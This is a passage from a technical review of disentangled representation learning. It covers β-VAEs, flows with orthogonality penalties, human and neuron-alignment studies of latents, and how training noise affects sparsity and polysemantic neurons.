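Any model that meets the same assumptions and matches the distribution of the data then recovers the factors, except for their order and a rescaling of each one. The rescaling can stretch or reverse a factor, but each latent still either always rises or always falls as its factor increases. Marconato and colleagues require this property for interpretability.

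The proof compares two models that fit the same data. After suitable rescaling, the factors of each model fill a cube, and a smooth map between the two cubes must take faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. Along the edges that meet at a corner, each latent of one model therefore corresponds to exactly one latent of the other. The assumption about joint variation extends this match from the corner to the whole cube. The proof relies heavily on that assumption because, as Allen notes, Buchholz and colleagues had shown that orthogonal columns alone do not identify the factors. The result is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem because that theorem makes no such assumptions about the map.

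Simon and colleagues illustrate the second condition with the position of a ball on a rectangular field. Cartesian and polar coordinates both have orthogonal columns. Every x can occur with every y, but the greatest possible distance from the centre depends on the angle, so the condition selects x and y. On a curved strip, such as one bend of a running track, it would select distance and angle instead. The factors a model can identify therefore depend on which combinations are possible in the data, whatever coordinates the user has in mind.

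The experiments used 720 normalizing flows, trained on points with three, six or nine known factors. Half were trained with the explicit penalty on non-orthogonal columns used in independent mechanism analysis. A flow used this way is an invertible map from data to latents, with no noise in its code, no posterior and no bottleneck, so it doesn't have to give up detail. Both groups fitted the data about equally well, but the flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with it often recovered them almost perfectly. They did about as well on dependent factors as on independent ones, although in the dependent case the flow also had to learn the distribution of its latents. The table compares flows with VAEs on six independent factors. The correlation is the average between each factor and its matching latent.

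| Model | Correlation | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without penalty | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Flow with orthogonality penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The flow without the penalty is a useful control because it is also trained to make its latents independent, yet it did worst. The ordinary VAE did better, even though its noise and KL term make it lose information. Noise is therefore one way to get orthogonal columns, but a direct penalty worked better on these data.

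However, Simon and colleagues used favourable data, which they generated with maps that have orthogonal columns. The penalty also requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images. With nine factors, recovery got worse, and some models got stuck with a latent space folded over itself. To prevent this, the researchers added a loss that keeps points near the boundary in place, but this loss requires some knowledge of the shape of the data. A VAE gets its weaker form of orthogonality from ordinary sampling, with almost no extra work.

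### Which directions the latents follow

Orthogonality depends on how pixels change, which often matches how people describe images. For the rectangles from the discussion of the impossibility theorem, changing the width alters pixels at the left and right edges, and changing the height alters pixels at the top and bottom. These two sets of pixels barely overlap, so the columns for width and height are nearly orthogonal for every rectangle. The columns for area and proportion are orthogonal only when both pairs of edges contribute equally, as in a square. Independent noise can therefore favour width and height over area and proportion, whereas the data distribution alone could not.

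When two factors have equally strong effects, the noise may not favour any direction. If the decoder's columns are orthogonal and equally long, they stay that way under any rotation, so the noise cost is always the same. Rolínek and colleagues placed points from a square in three-dimensional space and trained linear β-VAEs on them. With both sides of the square at the same scale, the latents came out at a different angle in each run, and the average disentanglement score was 0.51. Stretching one side by a factor of 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and a factor of 1.5 raised it to 0.98.

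Horizontal and vertical position in the simple shapes are close to this case, which left a gap in Burgess and colleagues' explanation. Simon and colleagues' second condition may fill that gap. The positions fill a square, so every horizontal position occurs with every vertical one, but not every position along one diagonal occurs with every position along the other. A non-linear encoder can stretch the horizontal and vertical latents separately until they match the normal prior. Latents that follow the diagonals would still depend on each other after being stretched this way. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

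In general, though, the favoured directions depend on small details of the data. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, point out that the 2019 proof shows only that the columns are orthogonal, not which orthogonal directions they follow. They prove that in linear VAEs the columns follow the directions found by principal component analysis, along which the data vary most. Non-linear VAEs respond instead to variation among similar images. They hypothesise that β-VAEs do well on the standard data sets because the directions of greatest local variation in those data happen to match the factors.

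To test this, Zietlow and colleagues altered the images slightly without changing the factors. They trained several β-VAEs and picked the one with the lowest MIG (the entangled model) and one with a high MIG (the disentangled model). They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image that would make it easier to reconstruct from the entangled model's code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled model's code. The pattern could change a pixel value by at most 0.1 on the simple shapes and 0.175 on 3D Shapes. They trained new models on the altered images, with ten seeds for each setting. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size to the original images. The table gives the average MIG.

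| Model | Simple shapes: original | Altered | Random noise | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D Shapes, the designed alteration removed most of the β-VAE's separation, while random noise did not. The results on the simple shapes are less clear, because random noise alone also lowered the scores, and it lowered FactorVAE's more than the designed alteration did. Zietlow and colleagues think the noise hid factors that change only a few pixels, such as rotation.

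Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), a non-VAE method, uses the order of images in a sequence to find the factors. The alteration didn't affect it, so the factors were still recoverable from the altered images. But the MIG of SlowVAE, a VAE that also uses sequences, fell from 0.53 to 0.13 on 3D Shapes. Information about time didn't protect it from the effect of the diagonal posterior.

Retuning the penalty didn't solve the problem. A much larger β restored some of the separation, but only once the models had begun to switch off latents they needed, so they could no longer represent all the factors and their reconstructions got worse.

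The experiment shows that a VAE's latents can lose their alignment with the factors even when the images look almost the same and the factors are intact. The alteration was designed to mislead this kind of model, so the result doesn't show that ordinary data would do the same. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real-world data have the local structure that the alignment depends on.

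## Tests with people, heart recordings and single neurons

Disentanglement scores compare latents with known factors, and most of the researchers discussed so far judged readability by looking at their own traversals. A few studies tested latents in other ways. In one, people operated the latents themselves, and in others, researchers used latents to explain medical predictions or compared them with neurons in monkeys' brains. To show that a noisy bottleneck makes latents more readable, such a study also needs a comparison with an autoencoder that has no noise and no KL term. Many of these studies don't include that comparison.

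### A test with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, measured readability with a task. A participant sees two pictures that the decoder generated from different codes. The target picture stays fixed, and the participant changes the other by moving sliders, one for each latent, until the two match closely enough. Someone who knows what each slider does can set them one after another, while someone who doesn't has to try sliders at random and watch whether the match improves. The main measure is the share of pictures that participants complete. They could skip a picture after 30 seconds of active effort.

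Ross and colleagues used two data sets, the simple shapes and a set of curves. Each curve is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave, and its five factors are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. For each data set, they tested a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders were the factors themselves. Each model had five latents. Fifteen people per data set, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tried all three models.

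| Data set | Model | Reconstruction error | DCI disentanglement | Completed (%) | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Autoencoder | 6.5 | 0.14 | 15 | 6.9 |
| Simple shapes | VAE | 8.1 | 0.40 | 51 | 6.2 |
| Simple shapes | Ground truth | 8.9 | 1.00 | 75 | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.6 | 0.21 | 34 | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 3.3 | 0.40 | 63 | 4.1 |
| Curves | Ground truth | 0.0 | 1.00 | 83 | 4.0 |

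On both data sets, the VAE closed about 60% of the gap between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model, but it had a higher reconstruction error than the autoencoder. Because Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, they required a p-value below 0.00011 for significance. By this standard, completion rates differed significantly between the ground-truth model and the autoencoder, but not between the VAE and the autoencoder. The p-values for the VAE comparisons were 0.0009 and 0.002, which would have counted as clear evidence in a study with only those two comparisons. The VAE's advantage also depended on the measure. On the simple shapes, participants rated it nearly as difficult as the autoencoder, and their pictures were no closer to the target while they worked towards a solution.

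Three graduate students did versions of the tasks while thinking aloud. One was confused that two of the VAE's sliders moved the shape "in the diagonal way". A VAE's noise does little to prevent such diagonal movement. In the task with curves, another student quickly found the VAE's sliders for slope and height but had trouble with the ones for the sine wave.

A simpler test failed to detect these differences. Another 60 participants saw a picture and judged whether a hidden latent was low, medium or high, using other pictures as a guide. In one version with the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and only 65% with the ground-truth model. Students who tried the task said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the latent did. Some simple factors were also hard to judge this way, because a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks the same as one that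 has barely rotated. Correct predictions about a latent are therefore weak evidence that a person understands it if they could have made them by comparing pictures.

### Handwritten digits

The same group then tested models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the only known factor is the digit itself. They added InfoGAN, a β-TCVAE with β = 10, and a version of the β-TCVAE trained with the digit labels. This last model had a separate control for choosing the digit. Each model had five latents for the digit's style, and a separate group of 15 participants tried each one.

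| Model | Reconstruction error | Completed (%) | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 15.5 | 38 | 5.6 |
| VAE | 16.2 | 40 | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | – | 51 | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 25.4 | 62 | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 20.8 | 73 | 3.4 |

The ordinary VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder here. Participants completed many more pictures with the β-TCVAE, but its reconstruction error was over 60% higher. The reported means and standard deviations imply a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02 for the β-TCVAE's lead over the autoencoder in completed pictures, which is suggestive but well above the threshold Ross and colleagues set. The clearest improvement came from the digit labels, which is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' finding that a little supervision helps a lot.

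The task also favours models that lose detail, because the targets are the model's own drawings. If a model can't produce an unusual flourish, no participant has to reproduce one. It may also be easier to hit a target by luck when the model can produce fewer different pictures. Ross and colleagues gave two counterexamples to this explanation. Participants did better with the labelled model than with the plain β-TCVAE, although the labelled model had the lower reconstruction error, and on the curves they did best with the ground-truth model, which had no error. These cases show that readability matters too. But the labelled model had the extra control for the digit, and the ground-truth model had the true factors, so luck could still account for some of the β-TCVAE's lead.

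Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to match at least one of the seven digits, which probably also helped the autoencoder. In a further test with ten latents, they kept 88% of the participants who used the labelled model but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder. The remaining participants completed 71% and 35% of the pictures, respectively. Since the exclusions removed the worst failures, the real gap may be larger.

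Ten students also tried the autoencoder and both β-TCVAEs and could write a name next to each slider. With five latents, on average only one participant in five could name a given latent of the autoencoder. Every participant named at least one latent of the β-TCVAE, but they often chose different names. They called one latent "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0", so it seems to have mixed writing style with digit identity. For the labelled model, everyone who named the digit control gave it essentially the same name, and several of the other names agreed closely.

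The study by Ross and colleagues gives the most direct evidence in this section that people can use a VAE's latents better than a plain autoencoder's. It can't show which part of the bottleneck is responsible, because the autoencoder lacks all three parts: the penalty, the noise and the diagonal posterior. Including a VAE with correlated noise would have helped to separate their effects, but the study did not do so.

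### Explaining predictions from heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Neural networks can predict several heart conditions from it, but doctors can't easily tell what a prediction is based on. The usual remedy is a heatmap that highlights the influential parts of the recording. In *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders* (2022), van de Leur, Bos and colleagues point out that a heatmap shows which part of the recording influenced the prediction, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the main spike of the heartbeat is highlighted, the reason might be its height, its shape or something else.

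Van de Leur and colleagues therefore had a β-VAE compress each recording first, and then predicted the diagnosis from the latents. They trained the β-VAE on 1.1 million ECGs, each reduced to one typical heartbeat, from about 250,000 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. It used 21 of its 32 latents. For the diagnoses that doctors commonly write on an ECG, they used logistic regression, which gives each latent a single weight. For weak pumping of the heart and death within a year, they used boosted decision trees. The table compares the results with those of a network that had a similar architecture to the encoder but was trained to make the predictions directly. Each score is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

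| Prediction | Test patients | From the latents | Direct network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ECG diagnoses | 965 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Weak pumping | 5,669 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Death within a year | 70,979 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The loss of accuracy was small on average but larger for two diagnoses, an enlarged left ventricle and low voltage. Both depend on the height of the main spike, which the β-VAE did not always reproduce correctly. It also reconstructed rare patterns less accurately. The correlation between original and reconstructed heartbeats averaged 0.90, but it was only 0.62 to 0.70 for ventricular tachycardia and for the pattern that suggests a certain kind of heart attack. A code that is good enough for most patients may therefore omit what matters for an unusual one.

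van de Leur and colleagues, several of whom are cardiologists, named the latents themselves. They looked at traversals and calculated correlations with standard measurements. One latent had a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate, so its meaning is clear. The duration of the main spike was harder to locate. Its best match among the latents had a correlation of only −0.47, which accounts for 22% of the variance. A raised ST segment, the part of the recording just after the main spike, appeared in two latents. Another latent reflected both delays in the electrical signal and the heart muscle's recovery after each beat. A doctor who reads these latents would need to consider several of them together.

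Even so, the names helped reveal a possible weakness in the model. A raised ST segment was one of the model's strongest signs of weak pumping. It can indicate an acute heart attack, which is common in a hospital but rare among healthy people at a screening. van de Leur and colleagues warn that the model might therefore do worse in the general population. A heatmap would have shown only that this part of the heartbeat mattered. However, the decision trees were not readable in themselves, and the group needed a separate method to estimate how much each latent contributed.

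The study did not compare its model with a plain autoencoder. A researcher could plot traversals of an autoencoder's latents and correlate them with heart rate in the same way, so it remains unclear how much the noise and the KL term helped. Van de Leur and colleagues also did not test whether other doctors would give the latents the same names. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues later trained a β-VAE on over 3 million recordings for the same purpose in *A Novel Variational Autoencoder Framework for Explainable AI‐ECG*.

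### Cells and galaxies

Biologists can measure how active thousands of genes are in a single cell, and they use VAEs to summarise the results. Kimmel (2020), in *Disentangling latent representations of single cell RNA-seq experiments*, tested whether β-VAEs and similar changes to the objective give separate latents to factors such as cell type and treatment. On simulated cells, where the factors were known, the latents matched the factors more closely than those of an ordinary VAE. The improvement partly carried over to real blood cells. The latents corresponded better to the experimental conditions and to the gene programs that characterise each cell type, but the code as a whole was worse for sorting cells into types. A heavier penalty may have removed some of the information that distinguishes similar types. Because Kimmel compared these models with an ordinary VAE, which already has a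 variational bottleneck, the improvement reflects the effect of changing the bottleneck rather than adding one.

Controlled comparisons with a noise-free code are rare in such scientific applications. *MichiGAN*, a paper on generating artificial single-cell data, includes one, with PCA as the noise-free code. In one of its simulated settings, the MIG was 0.56 for PCA, 0.39 for an ordinary VAE and 0.72 for a β-TCVAE. The order was reversed on Kim and Mnih's score, which was 0.36 for PCA, 0.44 for the VAE and 0.33 for the β-TCVAE. Whether the noisy codes were better than PCA therefore depended on both the penalty and the score.

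Some applications don't require anyone to interpret the latents. In *Out-of-distribution prediction with disentangled representations for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Lotfollahi, Dony and colleagues (2020) used a β-VAE to predict gene activity in types of cell that were missing from the training data. Good predictions show that the code generalises, but the individual latents could still be hard to describe. A latent that separates two groups could be hard to describe too. In *Unsupervised Variational-Autoencoder-Based Analysis of Morphological Representations in Magnetic-Nanoparticle-Treated Macrophages*, one latent of a β-VAE with β = 6 took clearly different values for treated and untreated immune cells. This shows that the treatment changed the cells' appearance, but a person still has to work out how.

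Alphonse and Scaife (2026), in *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy*, trained a β-VAE with eight latents on images of radio galaxies, which often have a bright lobe on either side of the centre. They chose β = 2.3 without labels, partly by inspecting the images. Lower values reproduced background noise, and higher values blurred small bright spots that astronomers care about. They also plotted the KL term and the posterior's average log variance against β and looked for where the curves crossed. Neither quantity measures how well the latents are separated.

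From the traversals, Alphonse and Scaife identified latents for the distance between the lobes, their difference in brightness, the galaxy's orientation and the number of components. Other latents changed the image in irregular ways that the researchers couldn't name. No single latent corresponded to the standard division of radio galaxies into those brightest near the centre and those brightest at the edges. The two classes overlapped along a gradient, which agrees with astronomers' view that many galaxies fall in between. The researchers described the latents themselves, and they didn't test the descriptions with other readers or include a deterministic autoencoder for comparison.

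The β-VAE mainly supplied varied versions of each image for training a second network. With the full set of other image changes, adding these versions left a simple classifier's accuracy at 84.6%. When random rotations were excluded, adding them raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.6%. The noise helped here by adding variety, which is a separate benefit from making the latents readable.

### Comparing latents with single neurons

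β-VAEs began with a theory of how the brain learns to see, and Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, tested that connection directly. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons from two macaques that had looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. The neurons were in a small area of the brain that responds mainly to faces. The group trained β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs, then compared each neuron's firing rate with the latents' values for the same faces.

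Their main measure, *alignment*, starts with a regression that predicts a neuron's firing rate from all the latents at once and pushes unnecessary weights to zero. Alignment is high if most of the weight falls on one latent and low if it is spread evenly. DCI's completeness score uses the same idea, with factors instead of neurons. In the usual version of that score, a neuron that depends equally on two out of ten latents would get 1 − log 2/log 10, or 0.70, and one that depends equally on all ten would get 0. Several neurons can share a latent without lowering the score.

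The β-VAEs had higher average alignment than every other model in the comparison. The other models included PCA, ICA, two networks trained to recognise faces, and plain autoencoders and ordinary VAEs with the same architecture as the β-VAEs. They also included the active appearance model, which relies on landmarks that people place on each photograph, such as points around the eyes and mouth. The β-VAEs aligned with the neurons about as well as small random groups of the neurons did. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random weighted averages of all 159, the alignment fell sharply, so the latents matched individual neurons better than they matched arbitrary mixtures of them.

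The plain autoencoder makes this a controlled comparison, but Higgins and colleagues selected each type of model differently. They trained 400 β-VAEs and kept the 51 that ranked highest on Duan and colleagues' measure of agreement between runs. They kept the autoencoders with the lowest reconstruction error and the VAEs with the best training objective. Across all 400 β-VAEs, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.96 with alignment, so selecting for agreement also favoured models with high alignment. The autoencoders had no such advantage, so the real difference between typical models may be smaller than the reported one. The correlation doesn't depend on this selection, and it also held among models with the same β.

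A β-VAE with few active latents might also get a high alignment score simply because the weight can spread across only a few latents. To check this, the group tested a random baseline with the same sparseness and found that the baseline's alignment was significantly lower.

The β-VAEs differed from the other models in how they divided information among their latents, not in containing more information about the neurons overall. They captured only some of the ways in which faces differ, and the active appearance model with all its dimensions explained more of the neurons' activity. When Higgins and colleagues measured how much information the models and neurons shared in both directions, plain autoencoders and β-VAEs scored highest.

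This division let the group draw faces from fewer neurons. They paired each latent with a single neuron, estimated the latent's value from that neuron's firing, and had the decoder draw faces that the model had not seen in training. The β-VAE needed 12 neurons, the ordinary VAE 27 and the autoencoder 30. When 300 people ranked the drawings by likeness to the originals, the β-VAE did about as well as the ordinary VAE, and both did better than the autoencoder. However, the autoencoder and the ordinary VAE were better than the β-VAE at reconstructing faces from their own codes.

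### Naming the face latents

A latent can match a neuron without being understandable to people, because alignment only compares two sets of numbers. If a neuron responded to a fixed mixture of age, jaw width and hair length, a latent that encoded the same mixture would align with it perfectly, but a person would struggle to say what the latent represented.

Higgins and colleagues therefore tested separately whether people agreed on what the latents meant. They showed 300 people traversals of 11 latents, each applied to two faces, and offered 16 descriptions, such as "age", "smiling" and "face length", plus "none of the above". On average, 32% of participants chose the most popular answer for a latent, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71% across the latents and was above 30% for six of the eleven.

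This is evidence that some latents have recognisable meanings, but on average two thirds of the participants disagreed with the most popular name. Some chose closely related descriptions, such as eye size and eye distance. Others were split between gender and hair length, which may mean the latent changed both. The list of descriptions probably raised agreement, since it contained only terms that six people in a pilot study had already chosen for these traversals. Participants also didn't have to predict what a latent would do to a new face, which would have tested whether the names were useful.

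Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, likewise report that human raters could interpret most of their model's face latents, and that the latents helped predict activity in human brain scans. But people may find meaning in many smooth changes to a face, including those produced by a model without noise. Higgins and colleagues showed participants only latents from β-VAEs. The test could have shown whether the bottleneck made the faces' properties easier to name if they had also included the autoencoder's latents, which they had already compared with the neurons.

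## Noise in ordinary networks: sparser units or more mixed ones

Classifiers and language models have no prior that their hidden layers must match, but engineers often add noise to them during training, usually to stop them memorising the data. If noise alone encourages one meaning per neuron, it should do so in these networks too. There is some theoretical reason to expect this, but in experiments noise has produced both neurons that respond to fewer inputs and neurons that mix unrelated properties.

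### Keeping only what the task needs

Tishby and colleagues proposed the *information bottleneck* in 1999. A network encodes an input x as z and predicts a label y from z, and training minimises

H(y|z) + β I(z; x)

H(y|z) is the uncertainty about the label y that remains once z is known, and I(z; x) is the information the code z carries about the input x. This code only has to keep what helps predict the label, while a VAE's code has to keep whatever helps reconstruct the image.

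Both terms are hard to compute, so *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced them with bounds. The first term becomes a classifier's usual prediction loss, and the second becomes a KL term that reintroduces a fixed prior. The standard implementation, written out in *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023), uses a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior. The result is a β-VAE that predicts a label instead of an image.

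Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, studied what follows from the objective itself. They call anything that affects the input but is independent of the label a *nuisance*, n. If z keeps all the information about the label, then

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

The code depends on the label and the nuisance only through the input, so it can't carry more information about the two together than about the input. Because the label and the nuisance are independent, the code's information about the nuisance is at most its information about the input minus its information about the label.

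Suppose the images show ten equally common digits, each in one of four random colours. Identifying the digit takes log 10, or 2.30 nats, and identifying the colour takes log 4, or 1.39 nats. A code that always identifies the digit and carries 2.50 nats in total can contain at most 0.20 nats about the colour. If the total is only 2.30 nats, the code contains no information about the colour and is *invariant* to it.

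Invariance is a property of the whole code, and Achille and Soatto note that any one-to-one remapping of the code preserves it. They therefore also ask for low total correlation among the code's components, which they call disentanglement. Low total correlation is a weaker requirement than one latent per factor, since the rotated codes for the rectangles also meet it.

Their argument that noise lowers total correlation starts from a single linear layer, z = Wx. Each weight is multiplied by random noise with mean 1 and variance e^α − 1. They prove that the sum of I(z; x) and the total correlation, divided by the number of units, lies at or slightly above

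g(α) = −½ log(1 − e^(−α))

This is 1.18 nats per unit at α = 0.1, where the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, and 0.23 nats per unit at α = 1. More noise therefore allows less dependence between units.

The result assumes that the noise is log-normal and independent across weights, that the inputs are uncorrelated and without extreme tails, and that the units' values are roughly normal. Photographs violate these assumptions because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The bound also applies only to the sum, which could fall because the code loses information, even if its units stay just as dependent. For networks with several layers, Achille and Soatto bound the information in the last layer but not its total correlation.

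Their earlier paper, *Information Dropout* (2016), gave an algorithm for training on the bottleneck objective. *Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck* (2016) suggests that limiting information may not be enough to find the parts of an image. In a test with images containing bars, only the model that assumed sparse activity, with most responses near zero and a few large ones, recovered the original bars. When the input noise was correlated along the vertical direction, the model saved capacity by not encoding vertical features, so vertical bars could no longer be reconstructed from its responses.

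### Noise on the input

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) got sparse activity from a network whose objective had no KL term and no penalty on activity. They added Gaussian noise to images from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs, and trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer to reconstruct the clean versions. The hidden neurons used the ReLU function, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

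Noise silences neurons because of the ReLU. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias, and the input noise makes this sum fluctuate. Suppose the fluctuation has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise-free sum is +3, nearly all the noise passes through the ReLU, and the output has a mean squared error of about 1. At 0 the error is 0.5, and at −3 it is only 0.0002. When a neuron has nothing to contribute to an image, its sum should therefore stay far below zero. Larger weights don't improve the signal relative to the noise, because they amplify both equally.

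Noise can further increase the reconstruction error when neurons with similar weights are on together, because they receive similar noise and their errors can add up. The network can reduce this effect by having neurons respond to different patterns, somewhat as independent noise in a VAE favours perpendicular decoder columns.

The trained networks behaved as this analysis predicts. With more noise, the neurons' biases became more negative and fewer neurons were active for each image. Initially, no neurons were dead (inactive for every image), so the low activity did not come from only a few neurons ever responding. Many neurons came to detect edges at a particular place and angle, or spots that contrasted with their surroundings, as neurons early in the visual system of animals do.

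An edge detector is fairly easy to describe, but the evidence here is a visual comparison of the neurons' weights. Bricken and colleagues did not measure how many unrelated things each neuron responded to, and they only suggest that noise might help to remove mixed neurons. They also got edge detectors by fixing the size of the weights and replacing the noise with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute activations, but this left most neurons dead. Increasing the noise made reconstructions worse.

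For other tasks, much of the sparsity remained after the noise was gone. Bricken and colleagues trained small GPT-2 language models with noise in front of each of their three MLP layers, which process each word's activations separately, and then turned the noise off. At a noise level of 3, 6%, 2% and 13% of neurons were active in the three layers, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% in a model trained without noise. Performance did not change significantly. But in AlexNet, an image classifier, noisy training reduced accuracy on new images from 82% to about 62%, and the sparsity came from dead neurons.

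The activation function also mattered. Sigmoid and tanh neurons did not become sparse, because their output stops responding to noise at both ends of their range, so they can avoid the noise by being fully on as well as by being off.

### Two properties on one neuron

A neuron that is active on 2% of inputs may still have two unrelated meanings, each accounting for 1%. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) studied how this can happen even when a network has enough neurons to give each property its own, and so doesn't need superposition.

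*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, describes a toy autoencoder with n input properties and m ≥ n hidden neurons. Each input contains exactly one property. The model multiplies the input by a weight matrix to get the hidden activations, multiplies these by the matrix's transpose, and applies a ReLU to get the outputs. Training minimizes the squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations.

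The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, while the reconstruction error pushes weights up in proportion to their size. If Wᵢ is the list of weights from property i to the neurons, then, leaving out constant factors and interference from other properties, the size of each weight changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) · |weight| − λ

Large weights grow and small ones shrink until one neuron represents the property, usually the neuron that started with the largest weight.

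In an example with two properties, two neurons and λ = 0.1, property A starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.3 to the two neurons, and B starts with −0.8 and 0.3. ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.73 for both, so the larger weight initially grows in magnitude at a rate of (1 − 0.73) × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.116, and the smaller one changes at (1 − 0.73) × 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.019. Both properties end up on the first neuron, with weights of about 0.95 and −0.95, leaving the second unused. If B had started at −0.3 and 0.8, each property would have ended up with its own neuron.

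The shared solution works because of the ReLU on the outputs. When A is present, the neuron's activation is about 0.95, output A is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and output B is −0.90, which the ReLU turns into zero. The loss is exactly the same as with separate neurons, so training does not push the two properties onto separate neurons. If both had started with large positive weights to the same neuron, they would have interfered, and at least one of those weights would have had to change.

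Two properties have a 1/m chance of favouring the same neuron and a ½ chance of having opposite signs there. With about n²/2 pairs, the expected number of mixed neurons is roughly n²/4m. For 256 properties, this is 64 mixed neurons when m = 256 and 4 when m = 4,096, and the experiments matched the formula well. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 neurons. The report suggests, but did not test, a remedy that would add fewer neurons. A mixed neuron is duplicated, a little noise is added to the copies' incoming weights, and training continues in the hope that each copy takes over one property.

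The toy model makes sharing unusually easy because its hidden neurons can be negative. The sign of one neuron can therefore distinguish two properties, which isn't possible with a ReLU neuron. If the two properties occurred together, their contributions would cancel and both would be lost. One reader of the report predicted that mixing would fall sharply if properties often occurred together. The researchers agreed that this needed testing but thought that most unrelated properties rarely do. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to this reply. When two properties share one dimension, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas a linear decoder always misses at least half of each one's variance.

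### Noise inside the network

Lecomte and colleagues name both regularisation and noise in the neurons as causes of this kind of mixing. A small calculation shows how noise could favour it. The calculation uses the toy model without its L1 penalty, sets the weights to 1 or −1, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each hidden neuron. If A and B have separate neurons and A is present, the noise adds an average squared error of 0.04 to output A and 0.02 to output B, where the ReLU removes the negative half. If they share a neuron, output B is close to −1 before the ReLU, so the noise almost never lifts it above zero, and only the error of 0.04 in output A remains. This advantage depends on A and B never occurring together and on the outputs having no biases, since biases could also filter out the noise.

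Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron, as in Uppal and colleagues' model, doesn't favour any axes, so the shared direction could run across many neurons. Other kinds of noise single out neurons. Suppose the noise on each neuron is always +s or −s. A property on one neuron then receives noise of size s, while a property spread equally over two neurons receives none half the time and 1.41s the other half. The variance is the same in both cases, but a threshold of 1.2s would block all the noise in the first and only some of it in the second.

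Networks can also learn weights that reduce the effect of noise in their hidden layers. When Bricken and colleagues added noise only before the second or third layer of a small classifier, the preceding weights and biases grew so large that the noise hardly mattered. The loss had no KL term to prevent this. Adding noise to the input avoids the problem because the network can't enlarge the images.

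Dropout, which sets a random share of neurons to zero at each training step, is harder to counter by scaling up activations. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that dropout favours redundant codes. If dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers, a code without redundancy keeps a fraction (1 − D)ᴺ of its capacity. A code that corrects errors at every layer can keep 1 − D. With D = 0.2 and five layers, these fractions are 33% and 80%.

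A network can add redundancy without mixed neurons by making several copies of each single-meaning neuron, but mixing can protect the information better. Suppose four neurons encode two numbers, a and b, and the next layer can tell which neurons have dropped out. With two copies of each number and a dropout rate of 0.2, the network loses at least one number 7.8% of the time. If the neurons instead encode a, b, a + b and a − b, so that half of them mix the two numbers, any two neurons are enough to recover both numbers, and the failure rate falls to 2.7%.

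Standard dropout is equally likely to remove any neuron in a layer, so the network can't put an important factor in a unit with little noise, as a β-VAE does. It has to spread the information across neurons instead. This may explain why independent noise helps to separate factors in a β-VAE but discourages separation under dropout. Marshall and Kirchner found that networks trained with more dropout had more redundant activations, which supports the first half of their argument, but they did not count the meanings of individual neurons.

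Neurons can also become more mixed while superposition decreases, or the reverse. Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular directions rotated away from the neurons' axes produce mixed neurons, even though the directions don't overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that mixed neurons alone are not evidence of superposition.

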